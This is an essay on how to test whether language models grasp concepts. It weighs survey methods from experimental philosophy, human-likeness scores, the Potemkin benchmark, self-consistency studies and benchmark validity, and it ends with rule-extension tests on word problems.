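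For the first condition, Nadelhoffer and Nahmias propose to "go conditional". Researchers would state what they think competence involves, select the people who meet that standard, and report what those people say about a harder case. Anyone who prefers another standard could repeat the survey using that one. This seems the right way to run such a study, but it largely concedes Kauppinen's point, because the standard of competence comes from the researchers, not the survey. But Kauppinen's own method has the same weakness, since the speakers who corrected the philosopher over the years may all have shared a mistake.

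Ludwig thinks that screening and instructing people until we can trust their answers would amount to educating them in philosophy. He concludes that we should ask philosophers in the first place, just as we ask mathematicians about numbers. This comparison overstates philosophers' authority a little, because mathematicians can usually settle a disagreement with a proof, whereas philosophers still disagree about intentional action after decades of argument. Ludwig does allow that surveys can help philosophers notice when a theory has begun to distort their judgement.

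Some claims about what people think do not involve the three conditions. The philosopher Galen Strawson says that almost all human beings believe they are free in a way that makes them responsible for their actions in the strongest possible sense. His claim includes careless and confused people, so a survey is a good way to test it.

A survey can also help explain a disagreement. Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski asked people to justify their answers to cases like Knobe's, and the explanations suggested that there may be two concepts of intentional action, one about the person's motive and the other about what the person foresaw. If that is right, some people who disagree about the chairman are talking past each other, which Kauppinen thought absurd in the case of John.

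### Scoring a model by its likeness to people

Researchers who compare models with people have far more data than Knobe had. For the THINGS project, 12,340 people looked at sets of three pictured objects and chose the odd one out, making 4.7 million choices in all (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025, *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*).

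Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used these choices to judge the concepts of LLaMA3-70B, an open model that had gone through only the first stage of training. They first tested whether the model could supply the word for a description. Each prompt gave worked examples, such as "Earth's natural satellite" followed by an arrow and "moon", and ended with a new description and an arrow. The descriptions covered 1,854 everyday objects, a fifth of which were used for the examples. The model named the right object 79.5% of the time with one example in the prompt and 89.5% with 24. Another 66 models showed similar trends, and the larger ones generally did better.

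Xu and colleagues then checked whether the model was just copying from the prompt. They included the description they were going to test in the prompt, but with a wrong label, such as a random capital letter. When this was the only example, the model repeated the letter. As they added correct examples of other objects, it increasingly gave the correct word instead. A system that only looked up descriptions would have kept repeating the letter.

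Xu and colleagues compared the model with people using its internal activity instead of its answers. When the model reaches the arrow, its second-to-last layer contains a vector, a long list of numbers that the model uses to produce the word. The researchers treated two concepts as similar if their vectors were similar, and checked whether this predicted what people had said. The table compares the results with those of older methods that give each word a vector. A correlation of 1 means the vectors and the people put everything in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

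| What people did | Prediction from the model's vectors | Prediction from older word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the similarity of 999 pairs of words | Correlation of 0.78 | Correlation of 0.46 |
| Chose the odd one out of three objects | 52.4% correct | 43.5% correct |
| Sorted 962 objects into 23 categories | 90.6% correct | 77.9% correct |
| Rated things on 52 scales, such as the speed of animals | Median correlation of 0.82 | Lower on most scales |

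The figure of 52.4% is better than it looks, because people disagreed so often about the odd one out that Xu and colleagues put the highest possible score at about 67.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, so the model covered a little over half the distance between guessing and that maximum. It did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture. Xu and colleagues point out that people blind from birth also differ markedly from sighted people in what they know about colour. The vectors also helped to predict brain activity in three people as they looked at pictures of 720 of the objects.

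Xu and colleagues' results support their conclusion that a system can learn much of the structure of human concepts from text alone. They take this as evidence for Piantadosi and Hill's view that a concept's content lies in its relations to other concepts. But they warn that a model may not use these vectors when it writes ordinary text.

### Does the model give the same picture twice?

We expect a person to draw on the same knowledge of turtles in different tasks. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. Students in Belgium had listed the features of each item, in Dutch. A group of Americans chose which of two items was more similar to a third, and another group rated the similarity of every pair from 1 to 7. From each set of answers, the researchers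 made a map on which similar items lay close together. The distances on any one map accounted for 72% to 96% of the variation in the distances on another, even though the groups had done different tasks and one had worked in a different language.

OpenAI's GPT-3 did all three tasks too, but its maps agreed with one another less well than people's did. Its map based on features accounted for 72% of the variation in its map based on choices, compared with 96% for people's maps. Its map based on ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in either of the others. Yet GPT-3's feature map accounted for 89% of the variation in the human feature map. If Suresh and colleagues had stopped after that task, they would have concluded that GPT-3 organised tools and reptiles much as people do.

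GPT-3 is now old, and later models come closer to people. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), 20 people and five models rated 766 words on ten aspects of their meaning. GPT-4, two of its successors and a DeepSeek model all resembled the people more than GPT-3.5 did, though the resemblance varied by aspect. Xu and colleagues found that the relations between LLaMA3-70B's vectors hardly changed when they used different examples in the prompt. But they always used the reverse dictionary task, so this doesn't show that the relations would stay as stable across different tasks.

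Suresh and colleagues' method deserves more use than it gets, because it can reveal a problem without an answer key. If two maps from the same model conflict, at least one of them poorly predicts how the model will use its words elsewhere. Agreement between the maps would show less, since a model could group whales with fish in both.

### When people share a mistake

Suppose a tester asks 100 yes-or-no questions, uses the majority's answers as the key, and finds that a model matches the key 90 times. If the majority was always right, the model got 90 right. But if the majority was right only 90 times, the model's true score could be anything from 80 to 100. It would be 100 if the model disagreed with the majority on exactly the ten questions the majority got wrong, and 80 if it repeated those ten mistakes and added ten of its own. A model that matched the majority every time would repeat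 all ten mistakes.

Likeness to people therefore measures competence best when the people are much more reliable than the model. As models improve, the same score becomes harder to interpret. Studdiford and colleagues compared 77 open models with people on judgements of similarity and found that no standard benchmark fully explained why some models matched people more closely than others. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, a talk abstract from January 2026, suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. If so, two systems with the same overall match to people might differ from them in quite different cases.

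It can also be hard to tell whether people have made a mistake. Ludwig imagines asking passers-by whether there are more numbers in the series 0, 1, 2, 3, ... than in the series 1, 3, 5, 7, .... He expects most to say yes. Mathematicians say that there are equally many, because you can pair 0 with 1, 1 with 3, 2 with 5, and so on, without leaving out a number from either series. Ludwig thinks that the passers-by have the mathematicians' concept of number but haven't thought hard enough about it. But they could reply that the first series contains everything in the second and other numbers besides, which is normally a good reason to say "more". The two tests never conflict for finite collections, so it isn't clear that everyday use had settled which one applies to infinite ones.

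The same uncertainty affects Knobe's asymmetry in models. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) gave models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families 80 stories, half with a good side effect and half with a bad one. The models rated from 0 to 10 how intentional the side effect was. Before finetuning, they gave similar ratings to both kinds of story. After finetuning, all three models rated the bad side effects as more intentional. Raimondi and colleagues then ran both versions of a model on the same story and copied one layer's activity from the earlier version into the later one. Doing this at a critical layer was enough to remove the asymmetry.

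Raimondi and colleagues call the asymmetry a bias and present the copying as a way to reduce it. But if Knobe is right about the concept, the further training taught the models something about "intentionally", and the copying removed it. A tester who scored the models by their likeness to people would prefer the later versions, while one who thought that only the character's state of mind mattered would prefer the earlier ones. The earlier versions may also just have been bad at answering questions with a number, so their similar ratings may be weak evidence of how well they grasped the concept.

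### When people disagree

An answer key that records only the majority answer is the same whether the majority is 51% or 99%. Suppose that 60% of people call a certain post hate speech and 40% don't. A model that always answers yes will match a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, while a model that answers yes at random 60% of the time, matching the split, will do so only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The tester has to decide whether a good model should give the majority answer or reflect the whole population, because the two standards rank these models differently.

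Using more careful annotators may not remove the disagreement. According to *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026), even trained annotators systematically disagree about what counts as hate speech. A company that has to decide which posts to remove can write a policy and use it to set the correct answers. Those answers test whether a model applies the policy, but people who reject the policy can reasonably reject the answers too. A sociologist who wants to know how the public would react needs to know how people's answers split, such as 60% to 40%.

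People sometimes give different answers because they understood the question differently. Edouard Machery and colleagues asked students in New Jersey and Hong Kong to imagine that Gödel had stolen his proof from a man called Schmidt. The students then had to say whom a person is talking about when he uses the name "Gödel", if he has heard only that Gödel discovered the proof. They answered two questions of this kind and got a point each time they chose the thief. The Western students averaged 1.13 points and the Chinese students 0.63. Machery and colleagues took this to show that intuitions about names vary between cultures. Ludwig objects that "talking about" can mean either the man the speaker has in mind or the man the name stands for. If the two groups tended to interpret the question differently, they may not disagree about names. A model's answers could differ from either group's for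 the same reason, so testers should try several wordings before they score it.

### Funny jokes, red tomatoes and prime numbers

Kauppinen and Ludwig mostly discuss cases in which everyone could be wrong together. That is harder to imagine with "funny". If a joke never amused anyone who understood it, however relaxed and attentive they were, it is hard to see what could make it funny. Some philosophers call concepts like this response-dependent, because people's responses help to make an application correct. A simple version for jokes would be:

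> A joke is funny if and only if suitable people would be amused by it in suitable conditions.

On this account, people's reactions are more than evidence about whether the joke is funny. But to say which people are "suitable", we again need Kauppinen's conditions. We wouldn't count people who don't speak the language, heard the joke five minutes ago, or have just inhaled laughing gas. Defining suitable people as those with a good sense of humour would be circular if that only meant they laugh at funny jokes. A survey also records what people say, which may not match what amuses them, especially if their boss told the joke.

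The tester must also choose an audience. A joke about pension law might delight actuaries and bore everyone else, and neither group seems wrong. A model that predicts both reactions captures more about the joke than one that predicts only the average. Some people would say that a funny joke is one that deserves to amuse us, so we can laugh at a cruel joke and still deny that it was funny. If they are right, even a complete record of who laughed wouldn't show whether a joke was funny.

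Colour words are similar, but the suitable conditions are easier to describe. A tomato is red if it looks red in daylight to people with normal colour vision, and we can test their vision without asking them about tomatoes. As Kauppinen observes, we already disregard colour judgements made in certain kinds of light. On this view, everyone could be wrong about a tomato they have seen only under a green lamp, but people with normal vision couldn't all be wrong about one they see in daylight. Some philosophers would allow even that, because they identify redness with the way a surface reflects light, which wouldn't change if we all became colour-blind. The two views give the same answer key in ordinary cases, so a tester needn't choose between them.

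"Prime number" is different because people's answers don't determine which numbers are prime. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. 91 is 7 × 13, so it isn't prime, even if everyone says it is. People can easily make this mistake because 91 isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. We could redefine "prime" to include 91, but that would change the meaning of the word and leave the number's divisors the same.

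So the source of the answer key should depend on the concept:

| Word | What makes a use of it correct | Where the key should come from |
|---|---|---|
| "Prime number" | The number's divisors | A calculation |
| "Arthritis" | The medical use of the word and the state of the joint | A medical diagnosis |
| "Red" | How the thing looks in good light, or the property that makes it look that way | People with normal colour vision, in daylight |
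| "Funny" | On the simple account, the amusement of a suitable audience | The reactions of a stated audience, including any split |
| "Intentionally" | Disputed in cases like the chairman's | Cases that all sides accept |

For "intentionally", a tester can still include plenty of clear cases. In one of Ludwig's examples, the wind blows someone off a cliff, and nobody competent would say that he went over intentionally. A model that classified the fall as intentional would be wrong on any of the theories we have discussed. The tester can report the model's answers about the chairman separately, as a comparison with people, without marking them right or wrong.

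Most questions about similarity have no correct answer either. If people pick the banjo as the odd one out among a lion, a banjo and a car, and a model picks the lion, the model hasn't made a mistake about lions. It may still correctly identify a lion as an animal and a car as something else. The studies by Xu, Suresh and Studdiford and their colleagues are therefore quite informative about whether models organise concepts as people do, but much less so about whether models apply those concepts correctly. Testing that requires questions with right answers. People's wrong answers to those questions are still worth collecting, because an exam written for people relies on their misunderstanding things in predictable ways.

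## The Potemkin benchmark: models that define a concept and misapply it

Developers often test language models with questions from exams written for people, such as medical licensing exams and the Advanced Placement exams that American high school students take. A two-hour exam covers only a tiny part of a subject, so it relies on people misunderstanding the subject in regular ways to show who understands it. Mancoridis and colleagues worked out exactly when a few questions are enough to show understanding, then looked for models that would pass such an exam without understanding the subject.

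### Why a few questions can be enough

Mancoridis and colleagues describe a concept as a set of rules for classifying things. For "haiku", these are strings of text, such as poems and possible definitions. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that assigns 1 to strings that are valid under that interpretation and 0 to all others. They assume that exactly one interpretation, f\*, is correct. F<sub>h</sub> is the set of interpretations that people might have, so every member of F<sub>h</sub> except f\* is a way for a person to misunderstand the concept.

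A keystone is a set of questions that a person can get right only by having the correct interpretation. More precisely, it is a minimal set S of strings such that:

> if f is in F<sub>h</sub>, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

Suppose people make only two mistakes about haikus. Ann thinks a haiku must be about nature, and Ben thinks any three short lines will do. Here is how they and a model classify four poems:

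| Poem | Correct answer (f\*) | Ann | Ben | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 5-7-5 poem about a traffic jam | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The 5-8-5 poem about the dog | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A 5-7-5 poem about a frog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A limerick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two poems form a keystone. Ann gets the traffic jam poem wrong and Ben gets the dog poem wrong, so a person who gets both right must understand what a haiku is. One poem wouldn't be enough, because Ben gets the traffic jam poem right and Ann gets the dog poem right.

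The model also gets both right, but it rejects the frog poem and accepts the limerick. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. The questions such a model gets wrong, here the frog poem and the limerick, are called potemkins. An examiner who had taught only people would have left these two out because everybody gets them right.

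A keystone for people is therefore a sound test of models only if it also detects any misunderstandings that only models have. Mancoridis and colleagues say that keystones are valid for models if models and people have the same set of possible interpretations. It would be enough if every interpretation a model might have were also one that a person might have.

The framework also explains why teachers don't worry that a pupil who gets her sums right might mean quus. As far as we know, no pupil has ever understood "plus" that way, so quus isn't in F<sub>h</sub> and a short arithmetic test doesn't need to rule it out. We can't assume the same about a network.

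### Defining, classifying, writing and editing

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts: twelve literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and eleven psychological biases. They treated a correct definition as a keystone, or a sign of understanding, because they would trust a person who can define a haiku to know what one is. They then gave the models three kinds of task that required using the concepts.

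| Task | Example | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Is this pair of words a slant rhyme? | 0.55 | About 27% |
| Generate | Write a game in which both players have a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Fill in the missing part of this haiku | 0.40 | 40% |

(A slant rhyme is a near rhyme, and a strictly dominant strategy is one that does better than the alternatives whatever the other player does.)

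The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The potemkin rate is the share of questions a model got wrong about the concepts it had defined correctly, but for classification Mancoridis and colleagues doubled this share. Someone who guesses will get half of all yes-or-no questions wrong, and doubling turns that into a rate of 1. The classification rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27% of the answers were wrong, while the other two rates are ordinary percentages. (The version in the conference proceedings gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, but its figures for the seven models average 0.55.)

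The seven models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so these rates are out of date. DeepSeek-R1, the only one trained to write out long reasoning, had the lowest rate for classifying but tied for the highest for editing.

In the best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third, and the second with the fourth. Given a poem whose first line ended in "out", it completed the third line with "soft". When asked, it said that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme. The second and fourth lines ended in "frost" and "lost", which sound a lot like "soft", so the model may have matched the wrong lines. In another example, Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the third side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, which has to be more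 than 5 and less than 9. GPT-4o had just stated the theorem that implies this, but gave an impossible length.

Some of the tasks tested more than a grasp of the concept. In game theory, a model might have to invent a game in which, at equilibrium, one player chooses the first action with a given probability. Gemini 2.0 failed every task that asked it to invent a game, though it got only 18% of the classification questions about game theory wrong. It may have understood equilibrium but been unable to do the algebra needed to construct such a game.

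The pattern was reversed for psychological biases. Psychologists accepted every example of a bias that Claude 3.5 wrote and every edit it made. But when it judged whether people posting on the Reddit forum r/AmIOverreacting showed a bias, 31% of its answers were wrong. In one post, a young man worries that he isn't good enough for his girlfriend and complains that she hides her phone from him. The model had to decide whether he shows naive cynicism, the tendency to assume that other people have selfish motives. Three psychologists voted on each of these questions and the majority answer counted as correct, so a model could be marked wrong even if one psychologist agreed with it.

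### Does a model agree with itself?

A model that misapplies a concept might have a consistent but mistaken interpretation of it, as Ann does, or it might have no stable interpretation at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed the model each item it had written and asked whether that item was an example of the concept.

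They doubled these scores too, so 0 means perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning its answers conflicted on roughly a hundred of its 320 items. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model trained to reason, scored 0.03, or about five items. Claude 3.5 scored 1.04 on game theory, slightly worse than chance.

The inconsistent scores raise a problem for the framework because a model's interpretation is a function, which has to assign one value to each example. If a model offers "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme and then answers that they aren't one, it is unclear which value its interpretation assigns to that pair. The same problem arises when a model answers yes seven times out of ten. We could define the interpretation as the model's answers to one fixed question under one fixed setting, but a different question might then yield a different interpretation. Mancoridis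 and colleagues leave open how to translate a model's output into a judgement of validity. Definitions and essays also need such a translation before we can compare them with f\*.

Full consistency between writing and judging is also hard to achieve. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026), which studies a single model in both roles, notes that a generator has to divide its probability among many correct responses, while a validator considers one response at a time. The paper calls a model consistent only if it gives no probability to responses it would reject. Networks normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so a model that draws its words at random will sometimes write an example it would reject.

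### Does a grading slip show a missing concept?

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models grade their own answers. They started with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many school and university subjects. Whenever a model got one right, they asked it to write and answer five more questions about the same concept, and to rewrite answers to include a subtle error. The model then graded the answers in separate queries, and every unexpected grade counted as a potemkin. The overall rate was 0.62, again double the actual share, so about 31% of the grades were unexpected.

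"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" calls 0.62 a lower bound. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong, and the paper argues that both kinds of mistake reveal a misunderstanding. The test also misses every wrong answer that the model accepts, so the true rate should be higher. This argument supports a lower bound on mistakes, but it gives a lower bound on misunderstandings only if every mistake comes from a misunderstanding.

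The paper's own illustration makes this doubtful. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a question about a stranger at a family reunion who says that her dad's grandfather and your mum's grandfather were brothers. Claude correctly answered that the two of you are third cousins, since one brother is her great-grandfather and the other is yours. As the grader, Claude then marked this answer wrong. But plenty of people who know what a third cousin is would lose count of the generations.

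Suppose an ordinary good student answers 90% of the questions correctly and grades 90% of answers correctly, and her two kinds of mistake are independent. She will wrongly reject a right answer 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1) and rightly reject a wrong one another 9% of the time (0.1 × 0.9). So 18% of her grades are unexpected, and doubling that gives a potemkin rate of 0.36, the same as Claude 3.5's. We wouldn't normally say that she lacked the concepts. We would expect the overall rate of 0.62 from someone who is right about 81% of the time in each task.

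The instructions could also produce unexpected grades. The grader had to reject any answer whose reasoning wasn't completely correct, so it could fairly reject an answer for one careless remark. And if a model tried to add an error but left the answer correct, it could grade that answer accurately and still raise the rate.

If missing concepts were the main cause of both inconsistency and unexpected grades, the models that did badly on one test should have done badly on the other. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which were the least consistent about their own examples, had two of the three lowest rates of unexpected grades. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.5. Nine models are too few to show that models that do worse on one test tend to do better on the other, but the scores give no reason to think that the tests measure the same thing.

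Asking for an explicit judgement can also hide what a model knows, as in Hu and Frank's experiment on grammar. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) similarly compares models' probabilities with their explicit judgements across languages. It tested Google's Gemma 3 models after the first stage of training. In the best-resourced languages, the probabilities were more accurate than the judgements by 0.473 for the model with 1 billion weights, but by only 0.070 for the model with 27 billion. Asking for explicit judgements therefore probably explains few of larger models' mistakes.

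Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, give a more general reason not to conclude from a mistake that a model lacks a concept. They compare a model to a jury with no foreman and many jurors of varying ability. If the verdict is wrong, the jury may have lacked an expert, but an expert may also have been present and kept quiet, misread the case, run out of time or been outvoted. They think GPT-4o had some understanding of rhyme schemes, since it could explain ABAB and spot its own error, but that understanding didn't determine the line it wrote.

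They distinguish how deeply a model understands a concept from how much that understanding controls what the model does. This distinction helps describe the "soft" example, but it doesn't make the failure harmless. If you want a rhyming poem, the model has to produce the rhymes, and knowing the rule isn't enough. Conceptual competence, as we have been using the term, includes the ability to use a concept correctly across a sufficient range of cases. A model that keeps failing such tasks under good conditions lacks part of that ability, even if it has the rest, though a single failure is much weaker evidence of this.

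### People who can define but not apply

The models defined almost every concept correctly, so counting only correctly defined concepts excludes very few cases. The potemkin rates for using concepts are therefore close to ordinary error rates on the three tasks. These errors are evidence of potemkins only if people who can define the concepts wouldn't make them.

For some of the 32 concepts, being able to state the definition probably doesn't guarantee being able to apply it. An anapest is two unstressed syllables followed by a stressed one. That definition is easy to memorize, but many people who know it would still struggle to find the anapests in a line of verse. Students of game theory can recite the definition of an equilibrium and then calculate one incorrectly. If people can define "anapest" without being able to apply it, the definition isn't a keystone, and a model that does the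 same hasn't shown potemkin understanding as Mancoridis and colleagues define it.

They didn't give the tasks to people for comparison. Instead, they selected examples of mistakes that they thought a person who understood the concept would not make. They concede that a definition may not be enough, and that we might want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before believing she understands it. They therefore tried larger keystones, in which a model also had to classify up to four examples correctly.

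Mancoridis and colleagues then credited a model with understanding a concept if it got ten more questions right. The share of concepts that passed rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four examples, which they call a modest gain. But ten right answers in a row is a demanding standard. If the answers were independent, a model that got 85% right would pass about 20% of the time, and one that got 91% right would pass about 39% of the time. So the models may have been rather good at applying the concepts selected by the larger keystones.

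Other studies show why we need to measure people's performance rather than assume it. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (2026) re-examines a claim that models lag behind people in understanding simple statements. It argues that the original comparison overestimated people and underestimated models, and that both people and weaker models had particular trouble when a question invited a plausible inference. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in cause-and-effect problems so that the correct answer also changed. People and models failed in similar ways. Because people's accuracy was fairly low, the researchers tested a second group of 70 to check whether inattention alone explained the errors.

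Some model failures look unlike human ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that models that learn that A is B often can't tell you that B is A. They may be able to name a celebrity's mother, for example, but not the celebrity when given the mother's name. People also remember some pairs better in one direction, such as foreign vocabulary, so even here we would want a human comparison. GPT-4o's "soft" is a more convincing example, because it is hard to imagine an adult who knows the rhyme scheme, and can hear that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme, leaving that word in place. The examples make a good case that potemkins exist, but without human scores we can't tell from the rates how common they are.

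### Who decides what is correct?

Mancoridis and colleagues recorded only responses. They never looked inside the models, and many of their numbers come from comparing one answer with another. Yet the definition of a potemkin depends on f\*, the way a concept ought to be applied regardless of what people or models answer. They assume this normative standard from the start, and without it the frog poem would show only that the model disagrees with most people.

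In practice, the researchers relied on different authorities for different concepts. Computer programs checked most of the game theory answers, which is sensible because whether a strategy is dominant follows from the payoffs. Psychologists voted on the answers about biases, and the researchers themselves judged the poems and sentences that models wrote to illustrate literary techniques. Anyone who disputes a program's result can check its steps, but a two-to-one vote leaves room to argue that the model was right.

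Also, f\* assigns every string a 0 or a 1, but some concepts have no sharp boundary. A slant rhyme needs sounds that are similar but not identical, and there is no exact point at which two sounds stop being similar. A poet who thinks that English haikus needn't have seventeen syllables would reject the f\* in our table, and the dog poem might then count as a haiku. If it did, the model would have one more mistake even though its answers hadn't changed. So the responses can show that a model departs from f\*, but not that f\* is right.

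A self-consistency test needs no answer key, but it still relies on a norm against offering something as an example and then denying that it is one. This norm is much easier to accept than a particular definition of "haiku", but it also demands much less. Ann could pass by writing only nature poems and then approving all of them.

### Similar tests on newer models

The closest thing to a rerun is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), a larger study of self-consistency that tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts from existing benchmarks. It didn't repeat the comparison between defining and applying, so we can't tell from its results whether the 2025 rates have fallen.

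Scores range from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. When models gave an example of a concept and later judged it, the average score was 0.89. In another test, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" became the correct option, and then answer it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, with a standard error of 0.16, so we can't distinguish its performance from chance. GPT-4o, which had been so inconsistent in the earlier study, came close to perfect agreement on several tests in which it had to give examples or properties. The two studies used different concepts and prompts, and the scores seem to depend a good deal on those choices.

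Mancoridis and Hitzig then asked whether consistent models are more reliable. They measured how often each model repeated medical mistakes from a collection that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for scores on a medical exam. According to their statistical model, going from chance-level to perfect consistency roughly triples the odds of repeating a mistake.

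We shouldn't conclude that consistency causes medical errors, because the pattern appears only when we compare models, and there were just ten. Within a single model, the concepts it used most consistently weren't clearly the ones it got wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig also say that they need to separate consistency from a tendency to answer yes. A model that approves whatever it has written will look very consistent and never catch its own mistakes.

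Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, instead took their answer key from an international standard for software terms. They made a false version of each of 4,618 definitions by deleting a phrase or swapping some words for similar ones. They then asked six models whether each definition was correct. The table gives the results for three of the models.

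| Model | Correct definitions accepted | False definitions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% |

GPT-5.2 rejected two-thirds of the correct definitions. A test that used only false definitions would have missed this and made the model's grasp of the terms look excellent, even though a model that rejected everything would score 100% on such a test. Ejaz and colleagues read a sample of GPT-5.2's reasons for rejecting correct definitions and judged that 62% of them criticized the definition accurately but held it to too strict a standard. In such cases, the model may have understood the term but disagreed with the standard for how complete a definition has to be.

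The false definitions are open to dispute as well. In the standard, spare parts in standby redundancy stay inactive until a failure occurs "in a primary element". Ejaz and colleagues deleted the last four words and counted the result as false. GPT-5.2 accepted it, and its explanation supplied the missing idea. That is a mistake by a strict examiner's standards, though a colleague would probably consider it a sensible reading. The printed prompt also has a slot for the definition but none for the term it defines. If the models never saw the term, they had to guess which term they were checking, and the results are weaker evidence about their vocabulary than the title suggests.

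*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar method to measure the gap between knowing and using in tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think. It subtracts a model's accuracy on questions about what someone will do from its accuracy on questions about what that person believes. It reports both accuracies along with the gap, because a model that is equally bad at both would have no gap. The questions about behaviour also require common sense and knowledge of causes, so a gap needn't mean that the model failed to use what it knew about the belief.

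### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with tests of personality, which nobody can measure directly. They say a test has construct validity when its scores are evidence about the thing it is named after. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 32.4% compared models with people.

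An exam that works for people can mislead us about models. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. That does no harm when the candidates are teenagers who can all multiply large numbers given enough time. But a model's high score doesn't show whether it can handle larger numbers, because the exam doesn't test that.

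A model can sometimes answer correctly without the ability a test is supposed to require. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* describes this problem in the Winograd schema challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to. In one example, a tree has fallen on a roof and someone needs to get "it" repaired. The test's designers expected this to take common sense, but a model could choose the roof simply because text about repairing roofs is far more common than text about repairing trees.

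*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two checks from psychology. Convergent validity requires different tests of one ability to give similar results, and discriminant validity requires those results to be distinguishable from the results of tests of other abilities. If the two automated tests in the Potemkin study are both supposed to measure conceptual understanding, they lack convergent validity, because the models that did worst on one were among the best on the other. A study that gave many models several tests of the same concepts could show whether conceptual understanding is a single ability. Defining, classifying and writing examples may be better reported as separate skills.

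An examiner can also adapt a human exam by adding questions that people find too easy to be worth asking. In the haiku example, adding the frog poem to the first two would catch the model as well as Ann and Ben. But the next model might accept the frog poem and reject one about snow, so the examiner would have to keep studying new models' mistakes. Teachers had generations of pupils to learn from before they could write a short exam that worked.

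## Addition and geometry: does a model extend a rule to new inputs?

"Plus" is easier to test than "haiku". An examiner who tests models on "haiku" has to guess which poems the next model will get wrong, but every pair of numbers has a correct sum that a computer can work out, however long the numbers are. A model that has learned how to add, rather than memorised many sums, should be able to add numbers longer than any it has seen.

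In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) use Kripke's argument about plus and quus to argue for testing whether a model extends a rule to new inputs. They point out that correct answers to a finite set of questions can't show that a model has acquired the rule for all the others. They recommend testing abstraction and recursion, two abilities that they think let people go beyond the cases they have seen. Abstraction means replacing the details of a case with variables to get a formula that covers other cases. Recursion means repeatedly applying a procedure to its own results.

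### From eggs to ceramic blanks

Barman and colleagues tested abstraction with word problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions. In one, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The researchers asked the model to call these numbers a, b, c and d and give a formula for Janet's daily income. The correct formula is (a − b − c)d, which gives $18 with the original numbers.

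They then gave the model its own formula and a new story with the same structure. A laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, uses 53 for calibration, keeps 89 for testing and sells the rest for $17 each. The model had to put the new numbers into the formula:

> (347 − 53 − 89) × 17 = 205 × 17 = 3,485

For comparison, they asked the model to solve the laboratory problem directly. The table gives the results on 214 such pairs for two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3-32B (about 32 billion weights) and Qwen3-8B (about 8 billion).

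| Task | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the new problem directly | 91.6% | 90.2% |
| Solve it with the model's own formula | 86.9% | 72.0% |
| Solve it with the model's own formula when the largest number has 13 digits | 43.5% | 30.4% |

The two models score similarly when asked only for answers, but their scores differ by about 15 points when they have to use a formula they wrote themselves. A model can fail the formula task by writing a bad formula or by misapplying a good one. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems. It then solved 181 of those 191 with ordinary numbers, but only 90 with the 13-digit numbers.

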